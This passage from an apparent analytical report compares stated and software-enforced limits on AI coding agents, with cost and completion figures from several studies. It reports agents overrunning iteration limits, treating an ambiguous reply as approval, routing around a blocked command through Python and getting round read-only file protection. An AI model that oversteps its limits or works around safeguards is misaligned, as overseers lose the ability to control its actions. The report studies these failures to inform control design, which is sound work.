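The researchers also ran the tasks without the constraints. Across the same 14 configurations, the share of completed tasks was an average of 0.7 percentage points higher with the constraints. This doesn't prove that constraints help, or even that they do no harm, because individual changes ranged from −4.1 to +4.5 points and nobody measured how much results vary between repeated runs of the same agent. Over all 19 configurations, the average change was about +0.1 points, and for Claude Opus 4.8, adding the constraints lowered completion from 45.3% to 43.6%.

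The average also doesn't show how much following the constraints hinders an agent. Agents broke many of them, and an agent that ignores a rule isn't hindered by it. The constraints were also unusually easy to work under, since none was meant to block the task. The AI system that wrote them could see the reference solution too. It was told not to copy from it, but some constraints may still have given hints that offset the difficulty others caused.

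### Stated limits and enforced limits

A plan writer can put a constraint in the instructions or have software enforce it. *IACDM* (2026), which proposes a method for developing software with AI, argues for enforcement. An approval stage between people is a social convention, which the people it constrains can waive or rush. Such a convention is even less suited to a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads, so the stage should be a program that the model can't bypass by arguing.

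In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026), agents translated parts of a particle-physics program from Fortran into C++, and one loop reached 67 iterations despite a stated limit of 30. Abdo and Brom cite this study, though their own workflow consists almost entirely of written instructions.

An author agent translated files and a reviewing agent checked them, for up to five cycles. Each call the author made to the model during its turn counted as one iteration. In eight runs, a program called CodeScribe enforced the limits by inspecting every action the agent requested and refusing those that broke a rule. In three runs, Claude Code had the limits only in its instructions. The author's turns in those three runs often went over the iteration limit, and one reached 67 iterations. No turn in the eight enforced runs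 went over.

That alone is unsurprising, since software that stops at 30 will never reach 67. What matters is whether the agents still did the work. Two models ran under both arrangements:

| Model | Limits | Files translated in each run | Cost per file in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Enforced | 15, 14, 12 | $1.05, $0.95, $1.07 |
| Opus 5 | Stated | 15, 13 | $1.18, $1.88 |
| Sonnet 5 | Enforced | 3, 3 | $1.94, $2.09 |
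| Sonnet 5 | Stated | 3 | $1.12 |

With Opus 5, enforcement made little difference to the number of files and the cost per file was lower. With Sonnet 5, the cost was higher, partly because the agent kept requesting actions that CodeScribe refused. Dhruv and colleagues conclude that enforced limits made agents more efficient, but these figures support that only for Opus 5. The agent software differed as well as the enforcement, so even that saving may have another cause. (The saving of about two thirds in the study's abstract is for using a loop instead of many parallel agents, not for enforcing limits.)

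CodeScribe also let agents read, but not change, the file in which people recorded their approvals. A script would not open a new group of files while three finished groups awaited approval. The agent revising Abdo and Brom's book treated an ambiguous reply as consent, which an agent under these restrictions can't do.

Software enforces only the steps that somebody has built into it. In CXBench's normal setting, a program submitted each form, and only after the customer had confirmed its main fields. The agents still broke other requirements in four fifths of their successful runs. Yu and colleagues also scored GPT-5.4 as if the agent controlled the submission, and the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Without the checks on the submission itself, the share was 18.3%, and the difference from 20.8% could easily be chance. They report that they didn't rerun the agent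 for this comparison, so it's a poor guide to how an agent would act if it did control the submission.

An enforced rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. When CodeScribe blocked a chain of commands that an agent had tried to use to filter a table, the agent did the same job in Python, which was permitted. That was harmless, but an assistant who can't reach one upload service may find another, unless his computer has no internet connection.

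Written limits are still worth having. Lim and Neo's rule about read-only files completely stopped two of three models from getting round the protection. Abdo and Brom's workflow required agents to run tasks one at a time unless the user asked for parallel work, and the agents kept that setting in every project where nobody asked. Enforcement is most valuable where a single breach does lasting harm or where an agent might never stop. Developers seem to have accepted the second reason. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, even the simplest agent now has a time limit in its code and stops after several malformed actions in a row.

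### What do method constraints cost?

A limit can stop work that would have succeeded. *AgentDRC* (2026) varied how many passes an AI system got to correct errors in chip layouts. With a limit of four passes, the system solved 43.7% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts. With six it solved 55.7%, and with ten 57.6%, while the cost rose roughly in line with the limit. Someone who picked four because it sounded reasonable would have lost many good results to save a few cents. A limit on effort should therefore be tested before it is enforced.

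Rules about tools can forbid methods that work. AgentPex flagged 11 cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did sums in its reply instead of using the calculator tool that the instructions required. In one, it correctly added $248 and $259. The rule didn't help in that case, but it protects against a wrong sum that nobody checks. If a checker can easily recalculate the totals, it is simpler to test them and leave the method open.

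Each constraint also makes the instructions longer. In ANCHOR, agents did worse on groups of constraints with more connections between them. In Cline, agents respected 54.3% of the connections in groups with one connection and 44.0% in groups with four. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the extra connections may not be the cause. An AI analysis attributed 38.2% of the failures to agents not noticing the constraint, though it could only infer this from the constraint and the judge's reasoning. If that is roughly right, adding unimportant constraints could make agents more likely to miss an important one.

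Software can check method constraints quickly and cheaply, but reviewing the results takes people's attention. One AgentPex evaluation took 139 seconds and cost about two cents. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will start ignoring its reports if the tool lists every lapse of style alongside serious security failures.

AI reviewers can waste effort too. Abdo and Brom's instructions called for one review of each document, but in three projects the main agent ordered 51 repeat reviews. Thirty of them followed a review that had found no defect serious enough to block the work, and these 30 used half of the reviewer's tokens in those projects. However, six of the 30 found a blocking defect in the revised document.

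Approval takes more of the manager's time and attention than any other constraint. If the list has 300 pairs of duplicates, she has to approve 300 mergers, and by the hundredth she may be agreeing without looking. She could instead approve the rule for choosing a row, test it on fifty pairs and decide only the doubtful cases herself, such as customers who share an address. Blocking the assistant's internet connection takes far less effort, unless he needs it for the job.
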